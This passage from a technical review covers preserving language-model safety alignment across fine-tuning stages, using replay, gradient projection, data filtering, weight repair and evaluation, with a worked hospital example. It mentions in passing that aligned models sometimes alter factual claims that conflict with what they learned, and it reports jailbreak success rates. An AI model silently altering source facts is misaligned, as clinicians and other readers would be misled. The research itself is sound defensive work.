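When helpfulness training came second, an average of 84% of the safety gain remained, with a range of 64% to 105% across models and settings. When safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained on average. The two orders therefore produced different models, but both were closer to models trained only on safety than to models trained only on helpfulness.

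This need not contradict the evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, because the behaviour is different. Checking a medical record before changing a dose is both safe and useful, so helpfulness training should be less likely to remove it than to remove a refusal. Both of Plaut's stages also drew on the same tasks. A less encouraging explanation, which Plaut does not rule out, is that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much.

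### Why joint training found no better agent

Plaut also found that, across all the training runs, the more a run improved safety, the more it tended to reduce helpfulness (linear fit, $R^2=0.77$). Training on both goals at once followed the same trend, even though the training data included responses that were both safe and helpful.

The way Plaut built the joint dataset may explain this. Plaut ranked the two responses in each preference pair by the average of each response's safety and helpfulness scores, and the chosen response's average had to be at least 2 points higher. Since the maximum average is 3, the rejected response could average no more than 1. The table applies this rule to the scores Plaut describes as typical.

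| Agent's behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Can be the rejected response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | No |
| Completes the task recklessly | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 | No |
| Tries recklessly and fails | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–1.5 | Often |
| Checks, then completes the task | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |

The joint data therefore rarely, if ever, taught a model to prefer careful success over reckless success or refusal, the lesson it most needed. Joint training does not help much if the examples never show how to satisfy both goals. The rule also left far fewer pairs than in the other datasets, and Plaut names this shortage as a possible cause, along with the limits of DPO and a real conflict between the goals.

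### Forgetting depends on the two goals

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one goal and then another, drawing the goals from four preference datasets and testing both orders. The table shows how well the model retained the first goal, measured as the share of test response pairs for which training had strengthened its preference for the chosen response. A score of 50% means no overall change from the original model.

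| Dataset | First goal, then second | First goal after stage 1 (%) | First goal after stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 66.0 | 57.0 |
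| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 |

Forgetting was partial in five runs and absent in three. The UltraFeedback goals supported each other, since training on instruction following alone had already raised the honesty score to 84.3%. The strength of the training signal also affects forgetting. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF improved harmlessness much more than training on HH-RLHF did, and later helpfulness training did not weaken it.

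In both safety datasets, harmlessness held up better than helpfulness after a second training stage, as in Plaut's experiment. But Bhandari and colleagues scored prewritten responses rather than the model's own, and a model can still prefer the safer of two given answers yet write a harmful one itself.

Training order can matter even between two kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and then to refuse questions it could not answer, substantially reduced its general ability, while the reverse order preserved it.

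### The cost of adding safety last

If safety training comes last, no later stage can weaken it, but it can damage what the earlier stages taught. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in s1.1-32B, a Qwen instruct model that other researchers had trained to reason. They fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same kind of short reasoning trace and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning traces. They measured reasoning accuracy as the average score on three mathematics and science tests.

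| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen instruct model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy by only 7 points, but almost a third of the answers were still harmful. In another reasoning model, LIMO, SafeChain reduced accuracy on a science test by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

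Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable in this kind of pipeline, but their experiment doesn't establish that, because the safety stage contained no reasoning problems. Five passes through examples with short, fixed traces may have taught the model to keep its reasoning short on every question. Mixing ordinary problems with full traces into the safety stage could test this.

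### Steering safety updates away from capability

Gradient projection tries to reduce the alignment tax without much extra data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. They cannot take gradients of test scores, so they use the loss on a few hundred general examples instead. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$,

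$$L_{\text{gen}}(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)+\nabla L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

If the change is at right angles to the general gradient, the last term is zero and the general loss stays roughly the same. The method computes one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples about truthfulness. It turns them into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$, then removes those directions from each safety gradient $g$:

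$$\tilde g=g-(g\cdot u_1)u_1-(g\cdot u_2)u_2$$

The direction $-\tilde g$ reduces the safety loss fastest among all directions that leave the two general losses unchanged to first order. The method recomputes the general gradients every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT because they change as the model changes.

In the toy model, the capability gradient at $(0,\,0.9)$ is $(-2,-2)$ and the safety gradient is $(0,\,1.8)$. An ordinary safety step of size 0.05 lowers the safety loss from 0.81 to 0.66 but raises the capability loss from 1.10 to 1.36. Projection changes the safety gradient to $(-0.9,\,0.9)$. The same size step then lowers the safety loss only to 0.75 but raises the capability loss only to 1.12, so safety improves more slowly and capability degrades much less. At the capability minimum, the capability gradient is zero, so projection removes nothing and cannot protect capability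 on the first step.

Sun and colleagues trained two instruct models on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT and then DPO. They compared projection with replay, which mixed in 10,000 general examples. Higher scores are better throughout the table, and on StrongREJECT they mean safer answers.

| Model | Safety training | StrongREJECT | WildChat safety | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 |
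| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With replay | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With replay | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 |

Projection restored nearly all of Qwen's lost instruction following with little effect on safety. For Llama, it recovered about 60% of the loss but reduced safety somewhat. Replay also protected instruction following, but it reduced safety much more. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

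The paper's overall score exaggerates the improvement. It averages percentage changes over ten benchmarks, and projection raised it from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen. About 85% of that rise comes from SimpleQA, a factual recall test where accuracy rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. The IFEval results are more convincing.

It is also unclear why projection works as well as it does. Bhandari and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of their first and second goals and found it close to 90 degrees in every run, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. Projection would remove less than 3% of such a gradient's length. However, they measured only LoRA weights, and their goals differed from those in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where the conflicts may have been larger. Sun and colleagues leave measuring those conflicts to future work.

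*CARE-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to successive stages of reinforcement learning. It finds the main directions in which each completed stage moved the weights. It then treats the parts of later updates that oppose those directions differently from the parts that agree with them, whereas Sun and colleagues' method removes both.

### Ruyi2's two stages

*Ruyi2 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a production pipeline that trains alignment first and protects it with replay. China Telecom's AI institute started from the Qwen3 14B base model, continued pretraining it on about 800 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned it on about 4 million instruction examples to build Ruyi2.

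The fine-tuning has two stages. The first covers general instruction following, conversation, output formats and safety boundaries. The second focuses on science, programming and tasks with specific constraints, and mixes in general instructions from the first stage at a fixed ratio. A company might do something similar when adapting a base model to its own field.

The 14B model scored higher than Qwen3 14B on GSM8K (94.2% vs. 85.9%) but lower on IFEval (81.5% vs. 85.8%). Song and colleagues report no safety scores and no results for a version trained without replay, so it is unclear whether the second stage preserved the safety boundaries or how much replay helped.

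A developer who wants replay to protect refusals should choose the number of safety examples directly, not just the replay ratio. Suppose a tenth of the second stage is general data from the first, and safety examples make up 5% of that data, as they do in Olmo 3's Instruct SFT. Only one in 200 second-stage examples would then concern safety.

### When separate stages are enough

A later stage without safety data seems least risky when it changes the model only slightly and safety training has already covered the same kind of task. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 9B to operate a computer. They began with supervised fine-tuning on a mix of ordinary tasks, harmful requests to refuse, and ordinary tasks with an added hazard, such as a phishing page, that the agent had to avoid before continuing. They then used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks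 only. Task success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the rate of avoiding attacks fell only slightly, from 66.3% to 64.3%.

Reinforcement learning may disturb earlier training less than SFT does when used as the second stage. Wang and colleagues found that it makes smaller changes to the weights, and *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that extensive SFT can overwrite what a model learned through reinforcement learning. Separating the stages may also be less risky if the model learns safety before post-training, since Zhao and colleagues found that safety learned then largely survived SFT on general data.

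Joint training makes more sense when the later stage is supervised fine-tuning on a large or narrow domain dataset, especially one with many harmless requests that the model used to refuse. Such data can weaken refusals, and adding safety examples to the same run adds little overhead. These should include both refusals and safe ways to complete risky tasks. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, refusals accounted for most of the gain in avoiding attacks, while examples of completing risky tasks safely helped the agent remain useful.

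Large developers increasingly train specialist models separately and then combine them. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 combines them through on-policy distillation, in which the combined model generates its own responses and the specialists supply target probabilities for each token. Microsoft instead trains MAI-Thinking-1 on filtered responses from its specialists, then runs a short round of reinforcement learning on safety, over-refusal and style, with some science and coding data included to protect reasoning.

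Separate stages also require repeated testing, because a model that passes a safety test after the first stage may not pass it after the third. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn in sequence, argues that developers should measure forgetting over the whole post-training pipeline. In practice, this means repeating the safety and capability tests after every stage, including stages that were not meant to affect either.

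## How can a pipeline keep, restore and check alignment?

Developers can protect alignment before tuning by filtering the data, during tuning by replaying safety examples or restricting weight updates, and afterwards by repairing the weights or adding a safety prompt. Replay is a good starting point for most projects, but the wrong safety data can make a model less safe. Every method can reduce task performance or make the model refuse more harmless requests, so the finished model always needs testing.

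### Filtering the tuning data

Some harmless training examples weaken refusals more than others. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the riskiest ones before training. After tuning on harmless data, Llama 3 8B's activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but had shifted towards compliance, so the method scores each example by how far it would push the model in that direction.

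The method starts with 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. At one layer of the model, it subtracts the average activation on the refusals from the average on the harmful answers. The result, scaled to length 1, is the compliance direction $v$. The score for a training prompt $x$ with response $y$ is

$$s(x,y)=\left(\bar h(y)-h(x)\right)\cdot v$$

where $\bar h(y)$ is the average activation over the response and $h(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. The second term stands in for the answer the model would have given by itself, which saves the cost of generating one. If the response projects to 2.5 on the compliance direction and the prompt's last token to 0.7, the example scores 1.8.

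Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of the Alpaca and Dolly datasets and removed the highest-scoring 20%. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three sets of harmful prompts.

| Tuning data | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Alpaca, unfiltered | 61.8 | 47.5 | 34.5 |
| Alpaca, filtered | 32.5 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
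| Dolly, unfiltered | 80.5 | 80.0 | 59.7 |
| Dolly, filtered | 47.0 | 37.5 | 17.9 |

Which examples are removed matters more than how many, since another filter that removed the same number from Alpaca lowered the rate of harmful answers to DirectHarm4 prompts only to 58.3%. But filtering alone is not enough, because the model tuned on filtered Dolly data still gave harmful answers to these prompts about four times as often as the original model.

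An ordinary content filter is a poor substitute for DataShield scores. After the same model was tuned on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated safest, the DirectHarm4 rate was 55.3%, compared with 21.5% for random examples and 3.3% for the 1,000 with the lowest DataShield scores. The riskiest examples tend to be long answers to open-ended questions. A developer who wants a model to write well may need those examples, so it is worth checking task quality after filtering.

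### Replaying safety examples

Replay keeps some safety examples in the tuning data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared it with other methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 10,000 safety examples, half refusals and half helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful. They then tuned it on mathematics, code or film reviews. The replay methods kept safety examples equal in number to 5% of the task data.

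Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores each safety prompt with the scores $z$ that the safe model gave to every possible next token. It then adds a penalty to the task loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's scores. Ordinary replay trains only on the words of a refusal, while DER also preserves how strongly the model preferred those words to the alternatives.

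A-GEM computes a safety gradient from its stored examples and, if the task gradient conflicts with it, projects out the conflicting part. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety, and stores no examples. MagMax is applied after tuning. For each weight, it compares the change after safety training with the change after both safety training and task tuning, and keeps the larger change.

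| Method | Maths: unsafe (%) | Maths: correct (%) | Code: unsafe (%) | Code: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

Alssum and colleagues prefer DER, but A-GEM did about as well on this harmless data. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, DER had an unsafe rate of 2.3%, compared with 16.6% for A-GEM and 76.7% for plain tuning. Simply mixing safety examples into the data gave 5.8%, so most of the protection seems to come from the examples themselves. Cutting DER's safety examples from 250 to 50 raised its unsafe rate only to 3.5%.

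The protection made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. In the same test, the DER model refused 14.4% of them, compared with 1.3% after plain tuning. The benefit may also be smaller for published chat models, because maths tuning usually damages them much less.

### Tuning on several domains in turn

Each new round of tuning can make a model a little less safe. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and measured safety after each.

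| Method | Start | After medicine | After law | After code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 |

SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect the model's responses to those examples. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the variation. During tuning, SafeAnchor removes most of each update's movement along those directions. This is the reverse of projecting safety updates away from capability directions. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions on safety prompts. After tuning on each domain, it measures refusals and runs a short repair stage if they have fallen by more than 5%.

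Projection accounted for most of the improvement, raising the final score from 43.6 to 82.4. The complete method lowered performance on the three domains by 1.3 points. The order of the domains made little difference, with final scores between 83.9 and 85.2 for SafeAnchor and between 40.5 and 44.9 for plain LoRA.

The differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores, which are doubtful. Each score is the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score from TruthfulQA and a measure of freedom from social bias. Even if the model scored 100 on the other two, a starting average of 91.4 would need a TruthfulQA score of at least $3\times91.4-200=74.2$. Chen and colleagues measured 68% for the same model, though with a different scoring method.

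Mixing in safety data worked much less well here than in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, possibly because the examples came from a different source. Guo and colleagues took theirs from a general safety dataset, whereas Alssum and colleagues reused the data that had originally made their model safe.

### When safety data backfires

The choice of examples can determine whether replay helps or harms. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) compared plain LoRA adapters, replay, DPO and adapter merging in 216 runs, covering three small models in healthcare, law and finance. TinyLlama refused nothing even before tuning, so the useful results come from the other two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

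Plain adapters raised these two models' attack success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and replay raised them by a further 9.6 points. In the worst case, Gemma's rate after healthcare tuning was 11.8% with a plain adapter and about 56% with replay. Results also varied widely between runs. Three runs of Gemma on finance data, differing only in random seed, gave attack success rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%.

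The replayed examples came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences whose preferred responses are mostly helpful answers rather than refusals. An adapter trained on these responses alone raised Gemma's attack success rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. The replay runs also used more updates than the plain ones, so the data may not explain the whole increase. DPO made almost no difference because the model barely learned from it. The DPO loss stayed at about 0.693 throughout training.

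Merging shows how much a detail of implementation can matter. The aim was to add half of a safety adapter's update to the domain adapter's update, giving $B_dA_d+\lambda B_sA_s$ with $\lambda=0.5$. An earlier version of the study added the matrices separately before multiplying them:

$$(B_d+\lambda B_s)(A_d+\lambda A_s)=B_dA_d+\lambda(B_dA_s+B_sA_d)+\lambda^2B_sA_s$$

This gives the safety update a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5 and adds two cross terms that neither adapter learned. The faulty merge, which also left out part of the safety adapter, raised attack success by 9.1 points, while the correct merge raised it by 1.3. Even the correct merge did not make the models safer on average, and it lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by about 4 points.

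### Repairing a model after tuning

A developer who downloads someone else's fine-tuned model can still change its weights, though not how it was trained. If the original instruct model is available, blending its weights with those of the fine-tuned model restores some of the original behaviour. The developer can also add a safety vector, which is the difference in weights between an aligned model and a less safe copy of it.

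In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) propose a small patch that needs no training. They compute a refusal direction from the aligned model and turn it into a weight update that strengthens the model's response along that direction. The patch works on any model tuned from the same original, and a developer can remove it later.

They tested it on eight public models from the Llama 3.2 1B family. SafetyLock, one of the alternatives, changes activations while the model runs. Higher scores are better in every column.

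| Method | Refusing harm | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| Safety vector | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

The new patch reduced harmful answers the most, while the safety vector had fewer side effects. Both raised the average of the four scores by 2.3 points. On fine-tuned versions of the much larger Qwen3.5 27B, the patch improved the harm score by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6 points.

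These numbers are rough. If they are right, the original Llama 3.2 1B instruct model refuses 73% of the harmless requests, which seems too high. All three judge models agreed on only 22.4% of responses, and using only one judge could change whether the patch appeared to help.

Han and Takahashi also used their tests to audit the public models before patching them. The eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the original instruct model on refusing harmful requests. That average includes the Llama base model and a model that lost 14.2 points. The other six scored only 1.3 points lower on average. Four models tuned from Qwen3 1.7B gave harmful help about as often as the original, but scored 20 points lower on answering harmless requests.

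*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reuses the original model's refusal direction, in a patch for fine-tuned models. A simple version of the patch cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak against a medical version of Llama 2 7B Chat from 31% to 4%. The unpatched medical model already refused every plainly worded harmful request in the test, so testing with only such requests would have missed this weakness.

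### Retraining with 30 prompts

A short round of safety training is another way to repair a model. Latif and colleagues tried this on VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5 3B, using only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Their method, ESPG, makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. A judge model scores each copy's responses, rewarding safe replies to harmful prompts and helpful replies to harmless ones. The scores give an update direction $\hat g_t$, and the weights move by

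$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The last term pulls the weights back towards their starting values $\theta_0$, with strength $\lambda$, to protect what the model already knows.

The model's unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the Qwen model it came from, while accuracy on a set of maths problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the last term, the unsafe rate was 13.8%, and the difference from the starting rate could be due to chance. Training needed few prompts but 90,000 generated responses. The evidence comes from one training run on one model, the same judge model scored responses in both training and testing, and the researchers did not test for over-refusal.

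### When to use a safety prompt

Safety prompts, which remind a model to decline harmful requests, can help in training or in use. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proposed Pure Tuning, Safe Testing in 2024. The developer tunes the model without a safety prompt, then adds one when people use it. This may help because tuning teaches the model to comply in the format it sees during training, and adding a safety prompt afterwards creates a context that tuning affected less.

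ESPG does the reverse, including a safety prompt during training and removing it for testing. Without the safety prompt in training, the model might answer some difficult prompts unsafely every time, leaving no safe response to reward. ESPG removes it for testing because users of an open-weight model can leave it out, so the model needs to be safe without it. Pure Tuning, Safe Testing suits a company that controls its own service, while ESPG makes more sense for weights that other people will run.

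### Comparing methods at equal performance

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that safety comparisons should start from how well each model does its new task, because a method that stopped a model from learning anything would preserve its safety perfectly. They illustrate this with SafeLoRA, which adjusts a LoRA update after training. SafeLoRA treats the difference between the instruct and base models' weights as a guide to safety, and projects the update back where it departs too far from that difference. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct tuned on GSM8K's maths problems.

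| Checkpoint | Maths accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| Plain LoRA, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7 | 2.5 |

The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint gave half as many harmful answers as plain LoRA, with almost the same accuracy. It is a fairer comparison than the safest checkpoint, which had learned little maths. On science questions, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen3 8B was slightly less accurate than plain LoRA and gave more harmful answers (9.7% compared with 5.7%).

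A better comparison would set a required task score, take from each method a checkpoint that just reaches it, and compare the unsafe rates and over-refusal of those checkpoints. The developer should then confirm the result on new prompts.

Reading some of the responses also helps catch scoring errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen3 4B model appeared to give harmful answers 48.7% of the time. In many cases it had replied with a single letter, which Llama Guard misclassified as unsafe. Paramkusham found a similar error in keyword matching. Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate after legal tuning appeared to be 70.2%, but was 10.2% once the scoring program recognised refusals written with curly apostrophes.

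The choice of test prompts can also change the conclusion. After maths tuning, Llama 3.1 8B appeared safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts. A developer should therefore test with at least two sets.

### A pipeline for clinical summaries

Suppose a hospital has 6,000 anonymised patient notes with summaries written by clinicians, and wants a model to summarise new notes. The thresholds below are illustrative. A real project should set its own according to the harm an error could cause.

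| Stage | Data | Test | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a model | 300 validation notes, 500 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones | Summary quality, unsafe rate, over-refusal | Unsafe rate or over-refusal is above 5%: try another model |
| 2. Prepare the data | The 6,000 notes and summaries | Share of notes the untuned model declines to summarise | More than 2% declined: reword the instruction or return to stage 1 |
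| 3. Tune | The 6,000 pairs plus 300 safety examples | Stage 1 tests on every saved checkpoint | Unsafe rate or over-refusal rises by over 2 points: change the safety examples or lower the learning rate |
| 4. Repair, if stage 3 keeps failing | The original instruct model's weights | Stage 1 tests | Limits still not met, or quality falls by over 1 point: return to stage 1 |
| 5. Test the release version | 300 new notes and new sets of requests | Stage 1 tests plus clinicians' review | Any limit broken or any serious factual error: return to stage 3 |
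| 6. Release | Samples of real use, reviewed by clinicians | Stage 5 tests after every change | Any limit broken: restore the previous version |

The hospital has worked examples and needs only a short tuning run, so it should start from an instruct model. If it had billions of words of raw notes, it would make more sense to train the base model and then add the difference between the instruct and base weights. The harmful requests should include medical ones, such as those in MedSafeEval, which Chhabra and colleagues use to test medical models. The harmless requests should include notes about overdoses, abuse and self-harm, because a summariser that refuses these would fail when a clinician most needs it.

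In stage 2, DataShield scores can identify examples to review. Deleting those examples automatically would be risky, since it could remove the longest summaries or most of the notes on a sensitive subject. Any notes that the untuned model declines also need review, because tuning on them would train against its refusals.

The safety examples in stage 3 amount to 5% of the task data. Half could be harmful requests with refusals that explain the problem, and half could be harmless requests that sound alarming, with helpful answers. The original model can write the refusals if someone checks them. Among checkpoints that are within 1 point of the best summary quality and meet the over-refusal limit, the hospital should choose the one with the lowest unsafe rate.

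The 2-point limit reflects the size of the test. If two models each give harmful answers to about 3% of 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.03\times0.97}{500}}\approx0.021$$

or about 2 points, treating the two sets of results as independent. Detecting a smaller change reliably would take more prompts.

The simplest repair for stage 4 is to blend the tuned model with the original instruct model in several proportions. Each blend is a new model, so it needs the full set of tests.

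Stage 5 must use the exact version that clinicians will use, with any adapter merged, any compression applied and the final system prompt in place. The hospital should also run the safety tests without the system prompt if others will be able to download the weights. Some notes should record unusual but real events, such as a dose far above the normal range, because aligned models sometimes alter claims that conflict with what they have learned. The summary must report the dose as written and can flag it separately. If clinicians find no serious errors in 300 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, so they need to keep checking samples after release.
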